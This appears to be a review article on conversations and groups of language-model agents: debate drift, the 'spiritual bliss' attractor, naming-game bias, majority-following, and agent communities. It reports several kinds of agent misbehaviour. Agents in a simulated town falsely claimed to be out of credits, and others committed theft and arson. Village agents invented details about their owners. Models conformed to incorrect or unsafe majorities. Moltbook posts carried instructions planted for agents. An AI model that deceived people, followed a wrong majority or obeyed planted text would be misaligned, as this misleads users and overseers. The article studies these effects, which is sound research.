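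The wording of the messages provides independent evidence that some models influence their partners more than others do. A judge model rated the messages for traits such as flattery, rebuttal and comments about the conversation itself. When talking to a copy of itself, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 on comments about the conversation, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5, the next highest. Other models made more of these comments when paired with Claude Haiku. Similarly, models used more flattery when paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

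After every turn, each agent filled in a short questionnaire about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents usually drifted towards the middle, whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. Grok held its position, and its messages could come to resemble its partner's while their stated positions remained far apart. Convergence in language, like the agreement in Qian's transcripts, can therefore leave a disagreement unresolved.

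### The "spiritual bliss" state

Conversations also drifted when agents had no topic. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model with openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or silence. Across 200 transcripts, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

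Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way. The model also entered this state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, which gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. According to a summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Anthropic's Kyle Fish, even conversations that began with hostility reached this state.

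Ko and Geiping credit the writer Scott Alexander with a possible explanation. If a model has a slight tendency towards warmth or spiritual language, each copy may return a slightly stronger version of what it has just read. If each message strengthens the tendency by 10%, it is 17 times as strong after 30 messages. If each message weakens it by 10%, 4% of it remains. As in Okawa's equation for biased groups, a small difference in how agents respond to one another determines whether a bias fades or takes over.

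The explanation fits the gradual progression, and it predicts that models with different slight tendencies will end up in different places. It doesn't seem to apply to every kind of opinion. When Ko and Geiping's agents discussed political and social topics without assigned sides, their positions settled at a level typical of each model and didn't grow steadily more extreme. El and colleagues found a rightward drift in simulated groups, but those agents had personas and many more peers. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly, for example by measuring how much each reply intensifies the previous one.

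Later experiments found the state in other models besides Claude, though not in all of them. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran open-ended self-play conversations of 60 messages with seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the spiritual phases in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sorted the conversations into phases, using a scheme whose final stages were spiritual and symbolic language, so the exact boundary between the two groups may depend on this method of sorting.

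The subject that Claude models discuss most often has also changed from one generation to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarizes part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports on 200 conversations per model. The most common subject was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), whether the model was merely performing for Opus 4.6 (46%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%). The result for Haiku matches the habit that Ko and Geiping observed in debates on assigned topics, which suggests that some of these tendencies come from the model rather than from one particular prompt.

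A fixed number of turns can also produce behaviour that agents would not have reached if they could stop. When Anthropic let copies of Opus 4 end their conversations whenever they chose, the copies stopped after about seven turns, usually after discussing consciousness and expressing gratitude but before any spiritual phase. By contrast, according to *Section 7*, from the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's open-ended conversations with itself finished in circular talk about being unable to conclude.

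These conversations can affect answers to unrelated questions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave six models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, with and without a completed conversation beforehand. Scores rose on all four scales after the conversation, though the opening instruction seems to account for part of the increase. Unlike Qian's agents, these models could not see earlier answers to the questionnaire. The models with room to improve also gave safer responses to harmful scientific requests, with the largest gains after conversations that had reached the bliss state. But those conversations came mostly from different models than the rest, and harmful requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash also succeeded less often after a dialogue about arithmetic.

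## Experiments with large groups of agents

Conversations in ordinary language are hard to analyse step by step, because a reply may respond to anything in the previous message. Researchers who study dozens or thousands of agents therefore often reduce each message to a single word. They can then measure how an agent responds to every possible history and calculate what a whole population will do.

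### The naming game

Luc Steels introduced the naming game in the 1990s to study how a shared vocabulary can arise without anyone planning it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with language models. Each interaction has four steps:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice.
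3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. The program adds both words and the result to each agent's memory, which holds only the last five interactions.

The prompt doesn't mention a group or explain how the program picks partners, so an agent has no information that a majority exists and can't set out to follow one.

Ashery and colleagues paired agents in rounds within groups of 24 and had them choose from a list of ten letters. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With each model, groups settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

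In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent in its second interaction kept its letter after a match 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. This simple habit can't explain how the group reaches agreement, because when two mismatched agents both switch, they swap letters and the group stays as divided as before. Agreement depends on how agents respond to longer histories that include both matches and mismatches.

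### A bias that first choices don't reveal

Any letter would serve equally well as the group's convention, yet groups adopted some far more often than others. Individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which single agents already preferred by a wide margin. But groups also favoured certain letters when single agents showed no clear preference. When offered only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, a difference from half small enough to be chance, yet groups of these agents still favoured M.

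Ashery and colleagues traced this bias to the third interaction. The table shows the eight most likely histories at that point, each next to its mirror image, with Q and M swapped.

| History | Chance of choosing M | Mirror image | Chance of choosing Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M, saw Q; played Q, saw M | 84.8% | Played Q, saw M; played M, saw Q | 45.1% |
| Played Q, saw Q; played Q, saw M | 93.6% | Played M, saw M; played M, saw Q | 84.1% |
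| Played Q, saw M; played M, saw M | 100.0% | Played M, saw Q; played Q, saw Q | 99.6% |
| Played M, saw M, twice | 99.9% | Played Q, saw Q, twice | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same percentage on both sides of each row. The chance of choosing M, averaged over the eight histories, is 56.3%. Nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the first row, where the agent has failed to match twice. After that, M appears more often in agents' successful pairings, which strengthens its lead.

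So the bias is present in each agent, but only in how it responds to failure. A tester who asks a model once, with no history, will miss it, but could find it in a single agent by supplying invented histories. Ashery and colleagues also found the effect in models without fine-tuning, so training to follow requests can't be the only cause.

### Committed minorities

Once a group had settled on a letter, it usually kept it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter and gave no reasons. An agent lost points each time it met one of them, and the meeting replaced one of the records in its memory.

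The number of committed agents needed to convert the whole group depended on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In one condition, one committed agent among 48 Llama 3 70B agents (2%) was enough. With Llama 2 70B, it could take 16 out of 24 (67%). Thresholds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay between these extremes. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

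For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10% to 40% and a laboratory experiment on people that found a threshold of 25%. The figures for different language models aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 70B agents remembered three interactions and the others five, and a shorter memory fills with a new letter in fewer meetings. Still, the gap between 2% and 67% is so wide that a threshold measured on one model can't be used to predict the threshold for another.

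### Groups that amplify, create or reverse a preference

Letters carry little meaning, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues repeated the game with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman" or "old" and "young", in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026). They also studied far larger groups. Calling a language model for every choice by 10,000 agents would cost too much, so they measured each model's behaviour once and stored it.

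This is possible because the game has few histories. Each interaction can go four ways, since the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five interactions therefore has one of

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

possible memories. For each one, Flint and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. The simulated agents then drew their words at random according to these probabilities.

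An earlier version of the paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025), checks this shortcut. For 64 possible memories, it compares the stored probabilities with 1,000 answers that Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote out in full. The difference was significant for four of the 64 memories, and about three would be expected by chance alone.

The other models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, all from 2024 or early 2025. For each model and word pair, Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with groups of 24 agents. Some groups amplified their members' preference. Single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups chose "Mexican" more often than expected from this lean. Other groups developed a preference that single agents lacked. Single agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups mostly chose "African". Groups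 could also reverse a preference. Single agents favoured "straight" over "gay" in one case, but groups mostly settled on "gay".

The standard mathematical naming game keeps each agent's preference fixed and produces only amplification. The other two results require agents whose preferences change with their history, as in the table of Q and M.

Llama groups picked the same word almost every time, whereas GPT-4o groups had mild biases. When choosing between "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning. Testing agents one at a time therefore doesn't reliably show even the direction of a group's bias.

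Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning that a group's choice differs from its members' preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. A group that reverses its members' prejudice would therefore count as misaligned.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the favoured word won more often as groups grew:

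| Agents in the group | Groups that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, luck in the first few pairings can determine which word the group adopts. If each agent is equally likely to start with either word, the share starting with a given word will typically differ from one half by about 16 percentage points in a group of ten, 5 points in a group of 100 and 0.5 points in a group of 10,000. If agents' responses to their memories favour one word by a few points, luck can easily outweigh this bias in the group of ten but hardly ever in the group of 10,000.

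The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Group size could also change which word the agents favoured. Llama agents preferred "straight" when alone, but groups of six or more favoured "gay", so a safety test with groups of five would have missed the reversal.

Flint and colleagues also derived an equation for a group of unlimited size, in which chance averages out:

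dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + the sum over all i and j of x(i) x(j) P(i, j → k)

Here x(k) is the share of agents with memory k, and P(i, j → k) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term represents agents whose memory changes from k, and the second represents agents whose memory changes to k. This is a mean-field equation like Okawa's, but it tracks 1,365 shares instead of one average. All agents start with empty memories, so the equation has one starting point and one outcome, and very large groups therefore reach the same result in every run.

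The equation also indicates whether an agreement would survive a small disturbance. For most combinations, agreement on the favoured word is stable, and for some of these, agreement on the other word is stable too. A large group that started out agreed on the less favoured word would then keep it. According to the calculations in the 2025 version, agreement on either "White" or "African" is stable with GPT-4o, but agreement on "White" would break down with Llama. For "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable with Llama, and large groups remained mixed.

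The main patterns persisted when Flint and colleagues changed the memory length, the payoffs and the sampling temperature. But they tested only groups in which any agent could meet any other and all ran on the same model.

### The majority force

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, and the press reports of August 2026 were about this paper.

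In groups of 50, the behaviour of nine out of ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families fitted one curve:

P(first option) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the number of agents with the first option minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. The value β is the "majority force". If 60% of the group holds the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores this and tosses a coin, while one with β = 1 chooses the first option about 60% of the time. With β = 2 the figure is 69%, and with β = 3.75, the value that De Marzo and colleagues used to match GPT-4 Turbo's speed of agreement, it is 82%. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

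For capable models choosing between meaningless options, the measurements support Okawa's model, in which a majority's influence can be more than proportional to its size, over Choi and colleagues' counting model, in which it is proportional. The measurements don't settle what happens when agents have other reasons for choosing.

Whether a group becomes unanimous depends on both β and its size. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore have about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one only if

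β > (ln N) / 2

The required force rises from 1.7 for 30 agents to 2.2 for 80 and 3.5 for 1,000, but the actual force of most models weakened as the group grew. The critical group size is reached when the actual force falls below the required force. Above that size, the expected time to unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents.

De Marzo and colleagues put the critical size at about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still exceeded the required force at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not reach unanimity in any of 20 runs with 50 agents. Models counted options about equally well in short and long lists, so miscounting doesn't seem to explain why the force weakens in larger groups.

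The critical size tended to rise with a model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o came out after GPT-4 Turbo and its critical size was about one-twelfth as large.

A group can fall short of unanimity and still mostly agree. By the equation, a Llama 3 70B group just above its limit of 30 agents would settle with about 96% on one side and 4% on the other. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents broke up into ever smaller groups, but only because the researchers had programmed any group to split if it was not unanimous after about ten updates per agent.

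The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships without formal rules. No people performed the task, so the experiment doesn't show that agents are better than people at reaching agreement. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, also points out that the experiment didn't test two parts of real cooperation: dividing up work and resisting a majority that is wrong.

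De Marzo and colleagues' results seem to contradict those from the naming game, where groups of thousands usually agree. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent in the naming game sees at most five past interactions, however large the group is, so group size can't affect its behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a list that grows with every added member. Naming-game agents also lose points when they don't match their partner.

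### From bare choices to reasons

These tasks are simple enough for researchers to identify the exact response that starts a bias, as with the agents that failed twice in the game of Q and M. Nobody can yet do this for a debate in ordinary language. But the agents have nothing to discuss, because no word is better than another and a partner's choice is useful only for predicting the next choice. Agents in the naming game also earn points by agreeing, so their agreement isn't a sign of weak judgement.

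The majority force may be much weaker in a discussion than in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, where agents saw the others' options but had no memory of their own reasons or earlier choices. Qian's agents, which could read their own earlier answers, kept them more than nine times out of ten. Measuring β again after each agent has written down and defended a choice would show how much of the force remains.

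Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents added a brief justification to their word, and the program stored it in their partners' memories. Groups still developed biases that their members lacked, and these biases still grew with group size. This suggests that the mechanism still operates when agents exchange more text. Because of the cost, the test covered fewer group sizes, and it did not establish whether groups also reverse their members' preferences. Points still depended only on matching words, so a good justification could not make one word a better answer than the other.

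Exchanging reasons may help when answers can be right or wrong, since correct peers had the most influence in the discussions run by El and colleagues. Following a majority can still do harm in such cases. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that two follow-up preprints to De Marzo and colleagues' study found models conforming to incorrect answers and unsafe values.

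### People and agents in one group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and agents develop a convention together by writing free descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list of words. Each group had 24 members, and a program paired them at random in each of 40 rounds. Both partners described the same abstract shape, made of geometric pieces, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers did not tell participants whether a partner was a person or an agent. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a 2025 model that can process images.

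To find out who adapted to whom, Chen and colleagues represented the descriptions numerically, as Ko and Geiping did with debate messages. They averaged the first descriptions of the people and of the agents separately, then calculated for each participant

movement = distance from the other side's average at the start − distance from that same average at the end

| Agents among the 24 members | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side |
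|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents (0.82 against 0.58), but possibly by chance |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

When there were only a few agents, they adopted the people's way of describing the shape, and the group agreed slightly more than people did on their own. Agreement fell with eight or twelve agents. It recovered with 18, but the group now described the shape the way the agents did. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much they compared the shape to something in the real world, the final descriptions scored 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

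Chen and colleagues attribute the agents' influence to their first descriptions being much more alike than the people's, as one would expect from copies of one model, and to their changing their wording less over the game. The agents therefore acted somewhat like a committed minority, although nobody had told them to resist change. To test this explanation, the researchers took a group that included eight agents and told those agents to keep more closely to their own expressions. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, and the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. Telling them to adopt more from their partners reduced that influence without significantly changing agreement.

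The percentages at which the pattern changes are uncertain. The three-agent condition had only three agents in total, which suggests that each composition was tested with a single group. Members of a group influence one another, so a second group might have turned out differently. Similarity also depended on the model. It was 0.73 instead of 0.53 when eight agents ran on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, apparently because this model's descriptions varied too much from round to round to attract people.

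The measure of movement may also exaggerate how far people adapted. The agents started out so alike that their average lies close to descriptions they actually wrote. The average of many different human descriptions may not resemble any of them, so an agent that fully adopts one person's wording could still end up some distance from that average.

After the game, participants reviewed nine of their interactions, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. In groups with up to twelve agents, they were less willing when they believed the partner was an AI. In the group with 18 agents this difference reversed, but that group had only six people. Those six also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. They had come to use the shared wording without fully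 endorsing it, which resembles Deutsch and Gerard's normative influence more than persuasion. The similarity score they saw after every round may have encouraged this.

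## Products and agent communities in use

People already use conversations among agents to get advice, plan research and meet other people. These systems can run for weeks, serve real users and produce behaviour that nobody planned, which short experiments rarely do. But their operators seldom include a control or repeat a run, and on an open forum it can be impossible to tell whether an agent or a person wrote a message.

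### Asking a panel of models

The AI Roundtable, a free web tool from the company Opper, works much like the experiments on debate. A user types a question, lists the possible answers and chooses up to 50 models for a poll or up to six for a debate, according to Opper's *AI Roundtable*. According to Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable*, each model in a poll votes once without knowing that others are taking part. A debate begins the same way, but if the models disagree, each one reads the others' votes, reasons and names and then votes again. A reviewer model summarizes the transcript. Any debate that reaches a second round therefore lets users compare the models' votes before and after discussion.

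In Opper's recorded debate *One LLM must say yes, and only one LLM can say yes*, six models played a game they would all win if exactly one of them answered Yes.

| Model | First vote | Final vote | Reason for the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | No | Expected Gemini to stay on Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | No | Expected Gemini to stay on Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | No | Left the Yes to Kimi |
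| Sonar Pro | Yes | No | Too many Yes votes in the first round |
| GPT-5.4 | No | No | Another Yes would add to the collision |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | No | Another Yes would add to the collision |

The first vote failed because four models said Yes, and the second because none did. If each of the four had kept its Yes with probability 1/4, exactly one Yes would have remained 42% of the time (4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³). The models could see one another's names, so they could have let the model whose name came first alphabetically say Yes, but none used such a rule. The page lists the result as "Unanimous — No". The reviewer model's summary correctly calls the result a shared loss, but under the site's definitions the session counts as full agreement, with all six models on the winning side.

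Discussion did better on a question that spread online in February 2026, which asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, Wunderlich, posting as felix089, asked each model once, and 42 chose walking, so a majority vote would have been wrong. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a debate among four newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 switched to driving after reading the others' reasons, which made the panel unanimous. In a second Opper session, all five models ended up in favour of driving, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had argued for walking. In a third, one of six models still dissented at the end.

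The argument for driving, like the solution to the cube problem, is easier to check than to find. But three sessions that users happened to start aren't a fair sample, and nobody asked these models to reconsider alone.

Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* (2026) covers 32,219 public sessions up to 19 November. All the models agreed in 36% of completed sessions, and in 35% no answer won more than half the votes. These totals combine polls and debates, so they don't show how much agreement came from discussion. Sessions on each of the ten most popular subjects, which include AI, democracy and religion, produced less agreement than average.

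The site also ranks models by "win rate", which is how often a model's final vote matches the panel's. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 89.4%, but a high score is almost guaranteed. Of the sessions that ended in agreement, 55% were unanimous, 29% had a majority of more than two-thirds, and 16% had a smaller majority. If the rate covers only these sessions, the average panel member must score at least

0.55 × 1 + 0.29 × 2/3 + 0.16 × 1/2 = 0.82

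Opper itself notes that the rate measures agreement with the group, because the questions have no correct answer on record.

Another ranking counts how often a model that changed its vote credited another model for the change. Claude Opus 4.7 has 2,984 credits from 10,355 sessions and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 2,103 from 25,084, so Claude received about 3.4 times as many per session. Claude's arguments may be better, but the models can see who wrote each argument and may defer to a well-known name. The two models also didn't always have the same questions or opponents.

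A headline can show agreement that doesn't exist. In Opper's *How accurate are these round table discussions?*, six models split evenly between 41–60% and 61–80%, but the headline showed a majority for 41–60%. The answer options can also make a vote uninformative. In Opper's *what is the best way to have multiple llm models to debate*, the user asked for a method, but the models could only vote Yes or No. Four of the five voted Yes, which doesn't help the user run a debate.

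Wunderlich argues that agreement among five leading models is a stronger signal than any single answer. This holds if the models tend to make different mistakes, but he reports no test comparing panels with a single model or debates with polls.

### Councils and research teams

Andrej Karpathy's LLM Council, an open-source program from November 2025, replaces the second vote with a review. Each model answers alone and then ranks the answers with the models' names hidden. A "chairman" model then writes the final response. Hiding the names should reduce deference to well-known models. Karpathy presented the program as a weekend project and published no benchmark comparing it with a single model or a vote.

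Agents working as a research team have produced results that a laboratory can test. In the Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford built on GPT-4o, an agent acting as principal investigator leads meetings of specialist agents and a critic. A human researcher sets the agenda. The team designed 92 nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies, against the virus that causes COVID-19, and two of them bound better to recent variants in laboratory tests. This is good evidence that the whole workflow can produce useful designs, but it doesn't show how much the meetings contributed, because the workflow also used specialized protein-modelling programs.

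Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses debate mainly to choose among ideas. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, and others criticize or combine them. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate for the leading ones. Each win raises a hypothesis's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess. Ratings rose as the system used more computation, but they come from the system's own judgements. Laboratory tests provide independent evidence, and some of the drugs it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells. The tests don't show whether a simple vote would have selected the same drugs.

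### A village of personal agents

In June 2026, people staying at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long temporary community in California, could each have a personal agent. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, an account by one of the organizers, reports 239 agents. An agent could search the calendar, sign its owner up for events and negotiate with other agents about whether two residents should meet.

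Residents gave their agents 505 requests, which ranged from finding a co-founder to rehoming a large dog. Software from Index Network, one of the partners, identified 9,688 possible connections. The agents on each side could ask questions, demand evidence, and reject or accept the match. The system proposed introductions for 572 of the possible connections, about 6%. The people concerned accepted 147 of these introductions (26%), meaning that they began chatting. The summary of Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese article about the trial, describes the 147 as face-to-face meetings, which the organizers don't claim.

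Most of the negotiations were too short to be much of a discussion. Of 11,593 sessions, 82% ended within two exchanges, and for connections that people later accepted, the median session lasted 4.9 seconds. The agents mainly filtered possible pairs. To find out whether they did this well, the organizers would also have had to propose some rejected or random pairs and compare how often people accepted them.

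Before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that people with active agents would make more new acquaintances than people with dormant ones. The totals aren't enough to test this prediction, and even if the two groups differed, the reason might be that sociable people use their agents more. Cosmos Institute plans controlled comparisons for the next event.

One resident built a forum where the agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution. Huxiu reports that on 13 June two seemingly different agents, FollowtheFlowers and Agent Plaza 03, replied in the same discussion, but the records showed that both messages came from one account. It also reports that five days later an agent called PoolParty proposed packaging and selling the forum's discussions, and other agents objected. The organizers' write-up mentions neither episode, and Huxiu is not reliable on every detail. It says Hermes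 was the name one resident gave to an agent, but Hermes was the software that ran the agents. If both messages did come from one account, a reader who counted names would have overestimated how many participants supported an idea.

The organizers report that agents invented personal details and attributed ideas to owners who had never had them. One tester praised the setup, then found that the agent had written an interesting but false summary of their life. Such errors matter more when agents negotiate for people, because the other agent can't easily check what it is told. The agents also used up the computing credits that all residents shared, although each was only serving its owner.

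Agents also helped spend real money in a system called Simocracy, where residents created 82 "Sims" with written values and speaking styles. In each of ten rounds, the participating Sims separately estimated how much value further funding would add to each proposal, and a program combined their estimates to distribute $1,000. This resembled a vote more than a debate. Owners didn't confirm the allocations before the system recorded them. One owner said that their Sim "did vote pretty much how I would have", while another corrected a vote. Asking owners to rate the same proposals privately would show how well the Sims represented them.

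### Towns without people

The agents in Emergence AI's simulated towns do not represent anyone. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five towns with the same roles, rules and starting resources, and ran the towns for 15 days. The agents could talk, write posts and vote on laws, and they had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents could still commit them. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table combines the paper's results with crime totals from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The last column counts statements that the researchers confirmed were false using the simulation's records.

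| Town | Agents left out of ten | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 |

These figures come from one run per town, though Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that the general outcome stayed the same. They used the vendors' cheaper models and reject any ranking based on the results. Press coverage ranked the models anyway, and the headline of *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) called Claude the safest. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237.

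Emergence AI concludes from the mixed town that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours, but the evidence is thin. The two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. Huxiu reports that a Claude agent stole twice from the resident who had set fire to its home and the library. Retaliation would explain the thefts without any change in norms, and agents in the Claude town never faced the same provocation because nobody there committed arson.

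The Grok agents changed much more, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the influence of more peaceful neighbours. That is plausible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the mixed town. According to Huxiu, the residents voted 4 to 1 to expel them. Mira cast the deciding vote, because a 3 to 2 result would have fallen short of the required 70%. Emergence AI calls Mira's vote voluntary self-termination, but the only evidence of the motive is Mira's diary. The town's crime count then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues suggest may reflect growing restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven agents, including Flora and Mira, were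 gone by then.

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. In most of them, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when according to the records it still had some. Ten agents were alive in the town for 15 days, so the rate was 0.12 deceptions per agent per day. The Grok town had four in at most 40 agent-days, a rate of at least 0.10, so the two towns were about equally deceptive by this measure. Akkil and colleagues treat the Claude town's total as the worst of any town, but the total doesn't account for how many agents were alive or for how long.

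A language model flagged 28 deceptions in the mixed town, but the researchers could confirm only 12 when they checked the records. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of theft or arson that the model had mistaken for fabrications.

Claude agents also rarely disagreed with one another. Of the 332 votes they cast on 58 proposals, 98% were in favour. Akkil and colleagues interpret approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping, but the agents may also have approved the proposals because they were good.

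Agents in the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, use computers to send emails, build websites and pursue open-ended goals on the real internet (Tekofsky, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*). In June 2026 they had to organize a public event in San Francisco. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a plan, and the group merged the two before the human assigned to help them had said hello, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*. They then unanimously chose one of two venues, and the human signed the rental agreement. The episode shows that agreement among agents can have real consequences within hours, but nobody tested whether a single agent would have planned the event equally well.

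### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its members discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Screenshots quickly spread around the world. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Ning Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of the Moltbook posts that attracted attention. A security lapse revealed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and let people post as any agent. Four closely coordinated accounts wrote 32% of all comments, a share that fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. Another research group found that 2.6% of the site's content contained instructions people had planted for agents, which some agents may have followed.

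Li used timing to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The software behind the agents typically wakes them every four hours or more, whereas people prompt them at irregular times. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours give 1.44. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classifies 15.3% as autonomous because their CoV was below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because theirs was above 1. The rest were ambiguous.

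These shares are rough estimates, because an autonomous agent can also post irregularly. If it posts at random on a share p of its wake-ups, its CoV will be about √(1 − p), so it scores below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of them. The site was also offline for 44 hours during the study. One gap that long among 30 four-hour gaps gives an otherwise regular agent a CoV of 1.3, so the shares depend heavily on how the calculation treats the shutdown.

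Li checks the method using the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but an owner who logs an agent in doesn't necessarily write its posts. Signs of human prompting in the text, such as promotional language, were not clearly associated with timing.

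The evidence about the most famous posts is stronger. Li traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

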